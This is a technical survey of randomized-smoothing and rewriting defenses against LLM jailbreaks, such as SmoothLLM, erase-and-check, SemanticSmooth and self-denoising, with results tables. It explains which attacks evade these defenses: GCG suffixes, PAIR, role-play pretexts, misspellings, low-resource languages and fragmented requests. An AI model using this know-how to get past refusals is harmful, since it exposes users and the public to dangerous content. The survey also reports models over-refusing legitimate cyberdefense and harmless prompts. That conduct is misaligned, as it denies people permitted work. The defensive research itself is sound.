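Chen and colleagues report larger radii for attacks confined to the end of a prompt. They added 20 copies of a padding string to the end of each request and applied 25% noise to everything after the tenth token. With Llama 3 8B as the detector, the average radius was 6.41 tokens for random token replacement, 6.57 tokens for masking, and 5.26 characters for random character replacement.

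The guarantee covers replacing tokens in the padded region, but not inserting or deleting them, so an average radius of 6.41 does not mean that the detector can withstand any suffix of six tokens. The tests of actual attacks used suffixes of 20 tokens, about three times the average radius.

Leaving the first ten tokens clean probably accounts for much of the gain, since they may contain most of a short harmful request. The average radius rises to 12.35 tokens at a masking rate of 50% and becomes infinite at 100%. At 100%, the detector receives the first ten tokens followed by blanks, so nothing later in the prompt can affect its output, and it can't detect a harmful request that comes after the tenth token.

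An infinite radius can be wrong even when the first ten tokens contain the whole request. Someone might add an instruction to refuse the request and explain why it is dangerous, which makes the prompt harmless. A detector that ignored the addition would still flag the prompt.

### When the edits change the meaning

A certificate's radius is the number of token changes it covers, regardless of how much they alter the meaning. Suppose a harmful request and a harmless one differ by two tokens. A detector certified to flag everything within two tokens of the harmful request must also flag the harmless one, so false alarms are guaranteed once the radius is large enough to include harmless requests.

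Chen and colleagues express this limit as the Human Bound. For each harmful request, K is the smallest number of tokens whose information someone would have to remove to eliminate the harmful meaning. An ideal judge should change its verdict once those K tokens are gone, so its radius can be at most

K − 1.

The researchers estimated K themselves for each of the 50 requests, which gave an average bound of 2.12 tokens. This is only slightly more than the 2.02 tokens they certified for GPT-4o, so on these short requests the radius could not be much larger and still be desirable.

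The Human Bound applies to a real detector only if the detector agrees with the ideal judge on all nearby prompts. An overcautious detector can exceed the bound by continuing to flag requests that have become harmless, so a radius above it would be a sign of a worse detector.

The estimates of K are debatable. Chen and colleagues set K = 2 for an example request that needs both a harmful action and a target. But if the harmful meaning needs both, removing either one should be enough to remove it, which would make K = 1 and the bound zero. In the earlier request for a website for cheating on exams, removing "cheating" alone leaves nothing objectionable. If the researchers counted other requests as they did their example, the true limit for short requests could be lower than 2.12.

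The second limit, the Bayesian Bound, comes from the noise. If each token independently has a chance β of being hidden or replaced, the noise removes all K critical tokens in a share β^K of the copies. A detector that judges by meaning cannot flag those copies, so

p_A ≤ 1 − β^K.

Inserting this maximum p_A into the certificate gives the largest radius any such detector could achieve with that noise and threshold. For example, with K = 2 and β = 25%, the detector can flag at most 93.75% of the noisy copies.

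Combined with the masking formula, this limit gives an ordinary majority vote little chance of certifying a request. After d changes, the guaranteed share is at most β^d − β^K, and it has to be at least one half. With four critical tokens (K = 4), this is impossible at any masking rate, even for a single changed token. A request needs at least five critical tokens to be certified against one changed token, and at least nine to be certified against two. The researchers estimate that the average request in their test has about three.

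Longer requests can repeat the harmful meaning, so an attacker has to remove more text to eliminate it. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating each request up to five times. They used Llama 3 8B as the detector, with 25% random token replacement and the same low threshold.

| Copies of the request in the prompt | Certified radius | Bayesian Bound | Human Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
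| 2 | 3.26 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 5.34 | 6.16 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 6.62 | 7.96 | 14.60 |

All three figures rise, but the Human Bound rises much faster. With five repetitions, a detector could ideally withstand more than 14 changes, but the noise limits any certificate of this kind to about eight. The certified radius stays within 1.34 tokens of the Bayesian Bound throughout, so a more accurate detector would gain little at these settings. Most of the gap between the certified radius and the Human Bound comes from using noise that damages important and unimportant words equally.

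Repeating a request word for word lengthens it artificially. In a natural long prompt, the harmful part may be a single sentence among many harmless ones, and K may be no larger than for a short request. The test shows how the limits behave when K grows, but not that long prompts are easier to protect.

Chen and colleagues suggest varying the noise according to each word's importance. This could preserve more meaning, but the defense would have to judge importance from a prompt that an attacker may have altered, and the proof would have to account for mistakes in that judgment. They describe finding a workable certificate for such noise as an open problem.

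### Deleting the attack instead of drowning it out

A suffix adds text to a harmful request without changing the request, so a defense can try to delete the added text. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues introduced one such defense, erase-and-check, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. It erases tokens from the prompt, passes each shortened version to a safety filter, and labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any version.

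Erase-and-check tries every way of erasing up to d tokens, so if an attacker has added at most d, one of the shortened versions must be the original harmful request. It is therefore guaranteed to catch the attack whenever the filter would have caught the request on its own. The proof doesn't assume that the attack is fragile, and the version the filter needs to catch contains no noise.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. For a suffix of up to 20 tokens, the procedure erases tokens from the end and needs 21 checks. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, a 30-token prompt needs 4,526 checks to cover up to three insertions. The guarantee does not cover attacks that rewrite the request, because erasing tokens can't restore the original words.

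Checking so many versions raises the risk of false alarms. "How do I kill a Python process?" is an ordinary programming question, but erasing the word "process" leaves a question about killing a snake. Such cases may help explain why erase-and-check refused nearly half of the harmless prompts in the comparison of 15 defenses.

Chen and colleagues point out that erase-and-check resembles smoothing with an extremely low threshold, since a single harmful version is enough to flag the prompt. SmoothLLM's majority vote is at the other end of the scale. Lowering the threshold makes it possible to guarantee protection against larger changes, but also gives every harmless prompt more chances to be flagged as harmful.

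Random deletion can also give certificates that cover any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements, counted together as edit distance. RS-Del (Huang et al., 2023) does this for sequence classifiers, mainly for malware detection. It deletes elements of a file at random, classifies many of these shortened copies and takes a vote. If the deletions remove everything the attacker inserted, what remains looks like a shortened copy of the original file.

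The arithmetic is much the same as for masking. Even with a unanimous vote, certifying 100 edits requires a deletion rate of about 99.3%. At that rate, a program of a million bytes would keep about 7,000 bytes, which may be enough to recognize malware, but the twelve-word request to the landlord would lose every word in 92% of its copies.

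## What happens when the harmful request is written in ordinary language?

SmoothLLM is much less effective against jailbreaks written in fluent prose. In Robey and colleagues' own tests, it roughly halved the success rate of these attacks on two of four models. In a 2026 audit of six newer models, it made no clear difference on average.

Noise mild enough to leave a harmless question readable also leaves a role-play scenario readable. Protection then depends on refusal preservation, which means the model has to refuse the misspelled request.

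### Two ways for a noisy copy to be safe

A noisy copy produces no harmful answer if the model can't understand the request, or if it understands the request and refuses. Let u be the chance that the model understands a copy well enough to act on it, and r the chance that it refuses a copy it understands. The chance that a copy is safe is then

α = 1 − u(1 − r).

This is the same α as in SmoothLLM's guarantee.

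Breaking a GCG suffix raises r, because only the plain harmful request is left. A role-play scenario keeps its pretext despite the character-level noise, so r may hardly change. The defense can then increase α only by lowering u, and honest users need u to stay high.

Suppose that when a model understands a noisy copy of a role-play attack, it refuses 20% of the time. For half of all copies to be safe, u, the share of copies the model understands, has to fall to 62.5%, so the noise must make more than a third of the copies unintelligible. If honest questions are equally hard to read, more than a third of their answers will be useless. If u stays at 95%, only 24% of the copies are safe, and a vote over ten copies blocks the attack about 7% of the time.

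### Partial success against PAIR

PAIR uses one language model to write a jailbreak and revise it based on the target model's replies. Robey and colleagues tested PAIR's prompts for the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors, using ten copies of each prompt and 5% noise. They also tested a perplexity filter, which adds no noise and blocks text if a language model assigns it too low a probability.

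| Target model | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Share of successes that survived SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 81% | 47% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 15% | 12% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 43% | 25% | 50% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 4% | 1% | 25% |

With the same settings, only one in 58 of GCG's successful attacks on Vicuna still worked. The Llama 2 figures are too small to show much. The paper's main text gives a 29-fold reduction for GPT-3.5, but a fall from 76% to 12% is only about sixfold.

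The GPT-3.5 result is also weak evidence about ordinary language. The perplexity filter, which does not alter prompts, blocked most of the successful ones, so they must have been unusual in some way. They did not depend on gibberish, because deleting every word that was not in a dictionary left the success rate at 76%. Vicuna is the better test of fluent text because nearly all its successful prompts passed the filter, and the noise clearly had an effect there.

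One explanation is that the noise made some of the prompts unintelligible to Vicuna. At the same noise level, with twenty copies, Vicuna's advantage over guessing on PIQA fell by 20% to 41%, depending on the kind of noise, and the number of PAIR successes fell by 43%. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but we would expect losses of similar size if the noise made all text harder for Vicuna to process.

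This explanation fits GPT-4 less well, because GPT-4 could read far more scrambled text. The misspellings may have made GPT-4 more likely to treat the prompt as suspect, or damaged a detail the pretext depended on.

The vote may also have lowered the rates even without the noise. PAIR keeps generating prompts until one works, so some of its successes may be prompts that work only occasionally. If a prompt gets a harmful answer in 30% of attempts, a vote over ten unaltered copies will reject it 95% of the time. Robey and colleagues did not report a vote over unaltered copies, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from the noise.

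### The 2026 audit

Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, which people can run on their own computers. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. The prompts used role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings, and nobody had adapted them to get past SmoothLLM.

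The researchers used replacement noise at q = 10% and ten copies. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognize unsafe text, classified the answers, and three people checked a sample of its classifications.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% |
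| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% |

Before looking at the data, Pratap and colleagues predicted that SmoothLLM would leave the success rate at or above its undefended level. The mean fits that prediction, but the rise is only 11 more jailbreaks in 600 conversations, which could easily be chance. The four jailbreaks of DeepSeek-R1 could easily be chance too, as could the drop for Granite (p ≈ 0.32, meaning a difference at least this large would appear about a third of the time if SmoothLLM had no effect).

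Granite provides the clearest evidence that fluent attacks can survive the noise. After 10% of the characters were replaced, 49 of the 100 prompts still worked. Granite's attack success rate should have fallen close to zero if the noise disabled these prompts as it disables GCG suffixes.

The length of the prompts may have helped them stay effective despite the noise. They averaged about 400 tokens, and a long role-play prompt can state its premise and instructions several times in different words. A harmless one-sentence question lacks this repetition, so the noise could damage it more than it damages the attack.

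This may also partly explain why SmoothLLM did better against PAIR. Another possible reason is that the 2026 models read misspelled text better than Vicuna did. The two studies also used different prompts and noise levels, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

### Whose protection is it?

Pratap and colleagues explain their results by saying that α is close to zero, so the vote reproduces what the undefended model would have done. But if α were zero, every noisy copy would get a harmful answer and SmoothLLM would fail on every prompt. Gemma, OLMo and Qwen gave no harmful answers, so their α was probably close to 1.

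The researchers seem to mean that the noise has almost no chance of breaking the attack. SmoothLLM's α also counts copies that are safe because the model refuses them, so a model that refuses everything has an α of 1 even if the noise does nothing. The k-unstable condition describes only attacks that work on the undefended model, so it doesn't apply to a model that refuses everything.

Their practical conclusion still holds after this correction. Each of the four resistant models was safer against these prompts with no defense than Phi-4 or Granite was with SmoothLLM. But this advantage may not extend to other attacks. When Pratap and colleagues spread harmful requests over four turns of conversation, with a different defense in place, the attacks succeeded against the same four models between 5.0% and 75.7% of the time.

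The resistant models stayed safe in 396 of 400 verdicts with noise, which suggests that a model with firm refusals usually keeps them when 10% of the characters are wrong. These models can't be used to test whether noise breaks attacks, because none of the attacks worked on them without noise.

The vote could hide a moderate weakening of the model's refusals, though. If the noise made a model answer a fifth of the copies of every harmful prompt, it would answer six or more of the ten copies for only 0.6% of prompts, and a test with 100 prompts would show no jailbreaks about half the time. The vote would still protect the user, but a system that sent the model a single noisy copy would return a harmful answer to about a fifth of attacks.

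### Did the noise weaken Phi-4's refusals?

Phi-4 is the only model that SmoothLLM seems to have made more vulnerable to attack. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise preserves the attack's meaning but makes the text look less like the prompts the model learned to refuse. This would lead a model to comply if it was already close to doing so, but not if its refusals were strong. They present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence for it is limited.

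The rise from 24% to 38% has a p-value of about 0.03, but it is one of 30 combinations of model and defense that the researchers compared without correcting for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0017. If we count only Phi-4 and Granite under SmoothLLM, the two cases where a change in either direction could easily show, the threshold is 0.025, and the p-value is still slightly above it.

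The test also treats the answers with and without SmoothLLM as if they came from different sets of prompts, but both came from the same 100. A paired test would use only the prompts whose outcome changed. If all 24 original jailbreaks still worked and 14 new ones appeared, the p-value would be about 0.0001, which is strong evidence. If none of the original 24 still worked and 38 others did, it would be about 0.1. Pratap and colleagues have released their records, so other researchers could run this test.

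The comparison is also uneven because the undefended model answered each prompt once, while SmoothLLM took a vote over ten answers. Voting can raise the attack's success rate even without noise. If a prompt gets a harmful answer in 75% of attempts, at least six of ten answers will be harmful 92% of the time.

Voting probably can't explain the whole rise. For any single prompt, a vote over ten copies multiplies the chance of a jailbreak by at most 1.23, so voting could raise an average rate of 24% to about 30% at most. But the measured 24% is uncertain by several points. If Phi-4's true rate was 28% and voting raised it to 34%, chance errors of four points, down in the first measurement and up in the second, would produce the reported figures.

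Phi-4's success rate also rose under two defenses that reword or restore the prompt instead of leaving it misspelled, which is some evidence against misspellings as the explanation. Both defenses also use a vote, but voting doesn't fully explain the rise either, because Granite showed no such pattern.

If the hypothesis is right and noise weakens refusals, more noise should raise the success rate further on models like Phi-4, but only up to a point, because enough noise will make any prompt unreadable. Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM only at 10% noise. Repeating the test at several noise levels, and sorting the replies to single copies into refusals, confused replies and harmful answers, would measure u and r separately.

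### How misspelling changes refusals

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct measurement of how misspelling affects refusal. It contains 440 requests that a model might be expected to refuse, covering 44 topics from violent crime to unqualified legal advice. It also includes 20 altered versions of each request, including one that GPT-4 rewrote with misspellings. The table shows how often eight models fulfilled the requests.

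| Model | Original spelling | Misspelled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 35% | +5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 30% | +8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 36% | +1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 30% | +12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | 33% | −2 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 69% | +2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 69% | +1 |

Misspelling weakened refusals in some models but not in most. With 440 requests, Gemma's rise in compliance is far too large to be chance, and Llama 3 8B's probably is too. GPT-4o's 5-point change could be chance, and the other changes are negligible. Misspelling affected the larger Llama 3 model much less than the smaller one, although the larger model fulfilled more of the requests in their original form.

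These misspellings were meant to resemble human writing, so they were easier to read than text with random percent signs and brackets in its words. Replacement noise could therefore weaken refusals more than these misspellings, but it could also prevent more harmful answers by making requests unreadable. Xie and colleagues counted nonsensical replies as refusals, so their figures combine the two effects. If misspellings made a model refuse less often but confused it more often, the measured refusal rate could stay almost the same.

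Their judge at least agreed with human verdicts more closely than a keyword list of refusal phrases did. On a scale where 0% is chance agreement and 100% is perfect agreement, the judge scored 81% and the list scored 37%.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with the same 20 kinds of alteration. They don't report misspelling separately, only an average across six writing styles that include misspelling, slang, dialect and role-play. For three large closed models, all of which now have successors, this average was close to the rate for the original requests: 19.3% against 17.0% for GPT-5.5, 19.9% against 18.2% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 23.6% against 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.8.

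Slang was the most successful of all 20 alterations against GPT-5.5, at 26.1%, so even if the average hides differences between styles, misspelling can't have raised the rate by more than about 9 points. For the small Qwen2.5 1.5B, the rate rose from 13.1% to 24.1% across the writing styles. This again suggests that smaller models have less stable refusals, but not that misspelling caused the rise.

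Differences of a percentage point or less mean little in such tests. When Latif and colleagues ran one small model twice with identical settings, 37% of its replies to the benchmark differed at least slightly, and its fulfillment rate moved from 14.2% to 14.7%.

The earlier comparison of 15 defenses is closer to SmoothLLM's situation because it applied random noise to plain harmful requests. Its figures suggest that SmoothLLM made Llama 3.1 8B answer more of these requests. This result and those for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B make it fairly likely that damaged spelling weakens refusals in some smaller models, though the evidence from Phi-4 is inconclusive.

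Attackers, too, have made use of random variation in a prompt's characters.

### Why refusal might fail before understanding

Misspelling is most dangerous when a model can still understand a request but no longer refuses it. This could happen if refusals depend partly on particular words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyberdefense competition in which every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", but 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them.

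At 10% noise, "exploit" stays intact in only about half the copies. A model that relied on the exact word would therefore refuse less often, unless it could also recognize "expl#it". The competition data show that refusals can depend on vocabulary, but they include no test of misspelled terms, so they don't show how garbled the words can get before refusals drop.

Results for other languages show more clearly that models can understand harmful requests in forms they haven't learned to refuse. When Xie and colleagues translated their requests into Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, Gemma 7B's fulfilment rate was 55 to 60 percentage points higher than in English. Mistral 7B's was 28 to 58 points lower, apparently because it handled the languages poorly. Gemma seems to have learned enough of these languages to carry out the requests without its refusal training carrying over. Noisy English could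 have a similar but probably smaller effect, because it is much closer to the text on which models learn to refuse.

A model might also repair the request but still not treat it as it would a clean one. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares harmful requests that appear openly in a long text with ones that the model must piece together from fragments. Two versions of a small reasoning model with extra safety training refused every open request but refused the fragmented ones less reliably. They also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original model. Piecing together scattered facts is harder than correcting spelling, and a model may recognize a harmful request more easily if it writes out the corrected version.

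According to *HARC* (2026), a model that fails to detect harm while reading a jailbreak can still detect it while writing the answer. It may keep writing anyway, because detecting harm and refusing are partly separate processes inside the model. *HARC* introduces a training method that links the two, and it made models more resistant to four kinds of jailbreak. If the same holds for misspelled requests, a model could still refuse after failing to detect the harm at first because of the noise, and the defense would not have to make the prompt unreadable.

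## Can a defense change the wording and keep the meaning?

A defense can avoid adding misspellings by rewording the prompt, replacing some of its words or adding noise inside the model. On models from 2023, these methods kept much more accuracy on harmless prompts than SmoothLLM and usually stopped about as many attacks. They gave no consistent protection against the fluent jailbreaks in the 2026 audit, because a method that keeps the meaning of a harmless prompt can also keep the meaning of a jailbreak.

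### Rewriting the whole prompt

SemanticSmooth, which Ji and colleagues developed with SmoothLLM's creators, has the defended model rewrite the prompt and uses seven kinds of rewrite. The model can correct the spelling, put the verbs in the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate the prompt into French, summarize it, paraphrase it, or reformat it with headings and lists.

1. A small selection model reads the prompt and gives each kind of rewrite a probability.
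2. For each of ten copies, the defense draws one kind of rewrite with those probabilities, and the language model rewrites the prompt.
3. The language model answers all ten rewritten prompts.
4. A judge labels the answers, and the defense returns a random answer from the winning side, as SmoothLLM does.

Ji and colleagues trained the selection model on 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 harmless ones. They rewarded it when the rewrite it chose led to a refused attack or a correct answer to a harmless prompt. This was meant to teach the model to choose light edits for harmless prompts and heavier ones for attacks.

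SemanticSmooth makes two of the three assumptions easier to meet. Meaning is easier to preserve because the model receives normal English, and refusals are easier to preserve because the harmful request is spelled correctly. The defense still requires a fragile attack, but the attack must now fail when it is reworded rather than when its characters are changed.

The table compares SmoothLLM at 10% replacement noise with SemanticSmooth and with spelling correction alone. The last two columns show the share of instructions followed and the score on PIQA.

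| Model | Defense | GCG success | PAIR success | Instructions | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | None | 97.3% | 93.7% | 46.8% | 68.4% |
| | SmoothLLM | 2.7% | 50.0% | 18.7% | 25.6% |
| | Spelling correction | 16.7% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 66.8% |
| | SemanticSmooth | 4.0% | 22.0% | 44.2% | 67.4% |
| Llama 2 | None | 91.3% | 83.3% | 44.7% | 54.2% |
| | SmoothLLM | 1.3% | 36.7% | 14.3% | 20.4% |
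| | Spelling correction | 1.3% | 61.3% | 29.7% | 48.8% |
| | SemanticSmooth | 1.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 53.3% | 76.0% | 64.3% | 81.2% |
| | SmoothLLM | 1.3% | 33.7% | 34.8% | 54.5% |
| | Spelling correction | 13.7% | 34.0% | 53.8% | 76.7% |
| | SemanticSmooth | 4.0% | 6.7% | 59.4% | 78.5% |

Against GCG, SemanticSmooth came within three points of SmoothLLM. It did better against PAIR and lost far less performance on harmless prompts. Llama 2 lost the most performance, which Ji and colleagues attribute to its being worse at following the rewriting instructions.

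SmoothLLM's PIQA scores for Vicuna and Llama 2 are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models must often have given no usable answer. These scores are therefore not comparable with those Robey and colleagues reported, but they may be closer to what a user would experience at 10% noise.

The selection model accounts for much of SemanticSmooth's advantage. When Ji and colleagues chose among the seven rewrites at random on Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 46.7% of the time and the instruction score fell to 30.7%. The selection model probably works partly as an attack detector, and it had trained on prompts from the same three sources as the first three columns of results. But it also did well on prompts from other sources. Handwritten jailbreaks from one collection succeeded against Vicuna 10.0% of the time, compared with 19.3% under SmoothLLM and 42.7% with no defense.

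PAIR wrote the prompts in the table against undefended models. When it could revise its prompts against SemanticSmooth, its success rate was 36.0% on Vicuna and 22.0% on GPT-3.5, lower than the 48.7% and 39.3% for SmoothLLM. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) presents a newer defense that transforms prompts by a hidden rule, but it claims no robustness against an attacker who knows the rule.

Rewriting prompts is slow on one graphics card. Vicuna took 0.7 seconds per prompt with no defense, 7.8 with SmoothLLM and 51.4 with SemanticSmooth. With four cards in parallel, SmoothLLM took 0.6 seconds and SemanticSmooth took 3.4.

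### Correcting the spelling

Spelling correction adds no noise, so it depends less than any of the other methods on the prompt keeping its meaning when altered. It relies almost entirely on the attack failing when its text changes. It works fairly well against GCG because a corrector changes much of the meaningless suffix, but it has little to correct in a fluent jailbreak.

Spelling correction lowered PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 93.7% to 56.7%, which is surprising because, as Ji and colleagues note, PAIR's prompts rarely contain misspellings. Most of the drop probably came from answering the prompt ten times and taking a vote, though the model may also have reworded some prompts while correcting them.

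This is close to a vote over nearly unaltered copies, the control that the SmoothLLM experiments lacked. SmoothLLM's noise did only slightly better than spelling correction on Vicuna (50.0%) and no better on GPT-3.5, so the noise may have contributed little on those two models. The noise did matter on Llama 2, where PAIR succeeded 61.3% of the time with spelling correction and 36.7% with noise.

A developer could also try correcting SmoothLLM's noisy copies before the model reads them. Zhu and colleagues tested several ways of repairing misspelled questions, and none helped consistently. With Llama 3.1 8B, a spelling checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to wrong-key typos on questions about a passage, but it lowered accuracy further when letters were transposed. These effects were between one and four questions out of 100, so they could easily be due to chance.

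Asking the model to repair the text itself worked much worse on the passage questions, lowering accuracy from 73% with typos to 13%. Zhu and colleagues found that the model had rewritten parts of the passage that the questions depended on. Guessing yes or no would score about 50%, so many of the rewrites had probably lost the question as well. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, repaired the text more safely but improved the score in only one of four tests.

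The researchers also built a corrector that looks for unusual tokens and replaces them with similar words. It restored the original word 67% to 70% of the time but didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of eight tests. A wrong but fluent correction can do more harm than the misspelling, because nothing in the text then shows that the original word was replaced.

### Masking words and filling the gaps

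Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, hide whole words instead of changing characters. Their method works as follows:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and replace a random share of the words in each with a mask.
2. Ask the model to fill each mask with a word that fits.
3. Have the model answer the completed prompts.
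4. Take a vote on the answers, as in SmoothLLM.

If the mask rate is above 60%, the method deletes the masks instead, because so many guesses would probably change the meaning.

The researchers tested this on Vicuna with 50 harmful requests and ten copies of each prompt. They counted refusals separately from replies in which the model failed to understand the request. The remaining replies, calculated here by subtraction, were presumably harmful.

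| Attack and noise rate | SmoothLLM: refused | SmoothLLM: not understood | SmoothLLM: remainder | Self-denoising: refused | Self-denoising: remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 5% | 86% | 4% | 10% | 92% | 8% |
| GCG, 15% | 74% | 22% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| GCG, 30% | 24% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PAIR, 5% | 62% | 0% | 38% | 52% | 48% |
| PAIR, 15% | 72% | 4% | 24% | 72% | 28% |
| PAIR, 30% | 54% | 24% | 22% | 86% | 14% |

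SmoothLLM and self-denoising both stopped nearly all the GCG attacks at the higher noise rates, but for different reasons. At 30% noise, SmoothLLM mostly made the request unreadable, while self-denoising let the model understand and refuse every request. Self-denoising therefore relaxes refusal preservation most clearly, because the request the model has to refuse is correctly spelled.

Against PAIR, self-denoising had no clear advantage in preventing harmful answers. The remainder columns differ by at most ten percentage points, or five requests. When PAIR revised its prompts against each defense at 30% noise, the remainder was 32% for both. The two defenses' noise rates also aren't directly comparable, because masking 30% of the words leaves 70% of them intact, while replacing 30% of the characters leaves only about 17% of five-letter words intact.

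There is less evidence about harmless prompts. Ji and colleagues tested the model Alpaca on two classification tasks with 5% of the words masked. Its accuracy rose from 89% to 90% at judging whether film reviews were positive and fell from 85% to 84% at sorting news articles by topic. They did not run SmoothLLM on these tasks, and results at 5% are a poor guide to the effect of masking 30%, the rate that worked best against attacks. In classification, the vote is also taken over the copies' answers themselves, so it can correct a misreading, unlike the vote in the jailbreak defense.

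Filling in a masked word can produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning. If the defense masks "heater" in the request to the landlord, the model might plausibly fill in "sink". The user then gets an email that is polite but asks for the wrong repair, and nothing in it would cause the vote to reject it.

### Adding noise to word vectors

Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, leave the text unchanged and add noise to the vectors that represent its tokens inside the model. In the version with the best results against GCG and PAIR, each vector e becomes

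e′ = e + z · e/‖e‖,

where z is a random number with standard deviation σ. This changes the vector's length but keeps it on the same line, which the researchers hoped would preserve more of the word's meaning.

1. The defense makes ten noisy versions of the prompt's vectors.
2. The model predicts the next token of its answer from each version, and the most common prediction becomes the next token for all ten.
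3. After 20 tokens, the noise stops and the model finishes the answer from the clean prompt.

The method relies on the opening of an answer to determine the rest. A model that has begun to refuse usually continues to refuse, even though it can now read the intact attack. The noisy prompt can therefore lose some of its meaning, as long as it still leads to a suitable opening. The method also chooses the words of the answer by a vote across the noisy copies, so a single misreading can be outvoted. The defense still requires that noise break the attack and that the model refuse the noisy request.

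The table shows the results for Vicuna. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the answers to a fixed set of reference answers.

| Defense | GCG success | PAIR success | AlpacaEval | Prompts with all instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM, 10% noise | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| Vector noise, σ = 0.4 | Not given | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
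| Vector noise, σ = 0.8 | 9% | Not given | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Vector noise, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

At every setting, vector noise scored higher than SmoothLLM on harmless prompts. The strongest noise did best against attacks, but it lowered instruction following almost as much as SmoothLLM did. A developer has to choose one noise level for all prompts, so they can't get both the best result against each attack and the best result on harmless prompts.

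Hase and colleagues also combined ordinary character noise with their token-by-token vote. GCG then succeeded 44% of the time, and the AlpacaEval score was 47.5%. The vote can therefore explain only part of the improvement over SmoothLLM, and the vector noise seems to provide a better trade-off. But adding vector noise requires access to the model's internals, so customers who reach a model only through a company's interface can't do it themselves.

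### Is a faithful rewrite still a jailbreak?

Pratap and colleagues object that rewriting can't remove an attack that works through its meaning. If a role-play gets a model to answer, an accurate paraphrase contains the same role-play and should work too. They make a similar argument against self-denoising. In a long, coherent prompt, the 70% of words that remain visible largely determine the missing 30%, so filling the gaps restores the attack.

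Their audit tested both methods with seven copies of each prompt.

| Model | No defense | Semantic smoothing | Self-denoising, 30% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 32% | 36% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 62.5% | 28% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 16.00% | 10.66% |

The semantic smoothing results support the objection. The rewrites did not reduce the success rate on either vulnerable model, and the small rise in the mean could easily be chance. Ji and colleagues got very different results with a selection model trained on examples of attacks. If the audit used the rewrites without similar training, its test was closer to choosing among them at random, which was also much less effective against PAIR in the original experiments.

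Self-denoising fits the objection less well. Granite's rate fell from about 56% to 28%, when it should have barely changed if filling the gaps just restored each attack. The drop remains significant after correcting for all 30 combinations of model and defense in the audit. A vote can reduce the success of unreliable attacks, but voting alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because the other two methods that used a vote left Granite at 49% and 62.5%. The filled-in words probably changed something that affected Granite's responses.

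Phi-4's rise from 24% to 36% could be chance (p ≈ 0.064). Software errors ended 43 of the 600 self-denoising conversations, and the audit did not measure accuracy on harmless prompts. Self-denoising may therefore help some models, but a developer would have to test it on the particular model first.

### Does rewriting expose the request?

A rewrite can state a request accurately and leave out the pretext around it. A model that would answer a question inside an elaborate story might refuse a one-sentence summary of the same question, because the summary looks more like the requests it was trained to refuse. In the earlier formula for α, rewriting would raise r, the chance of refusal, without lowering u, the chance of understanding.

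Some of the results fit this explanation. On Vicuna, PAIR attacks succeeded 56.7% of the time after spelling correction, 44.0% after paraphrasing and 26.7% after summarizing, which discards the most detail, including the pretext. But summarizing also removed more of what honest users had asked for. It lowered the share of instructions followed from 46.8% to 29.1%, while spelling correction lowered it to 42.9%.

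Rewriting a prompt does not always remove its pretext. In one example from Ji and colleagues, the summary of a fictional scenario kept the fiction, the harmful request and the instruction to begin by agreeing. Even with GCG, paraphrasing dropped the suffix in only 17 of 100 cases and usually turned it into a plausible extra instruction, such as a tone or an output format.

The strongest result for rewriting comes from *SoK*'s tests of Llama 3.1 8B. Across nine kinds of attack, paraphrasing cut the average success rate from 34% to 0.67%, while SmoothLLM cut it to 20%. But other results from the same comparison suggest that paraphrasing did not work mainly by exposing the request.

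| Llama 3.1 8B | No defense | SmoothLLM | Paraphrase | Intention analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average jailbreak success | 34.00% | 20.00% | 0.67% | 4.22% |
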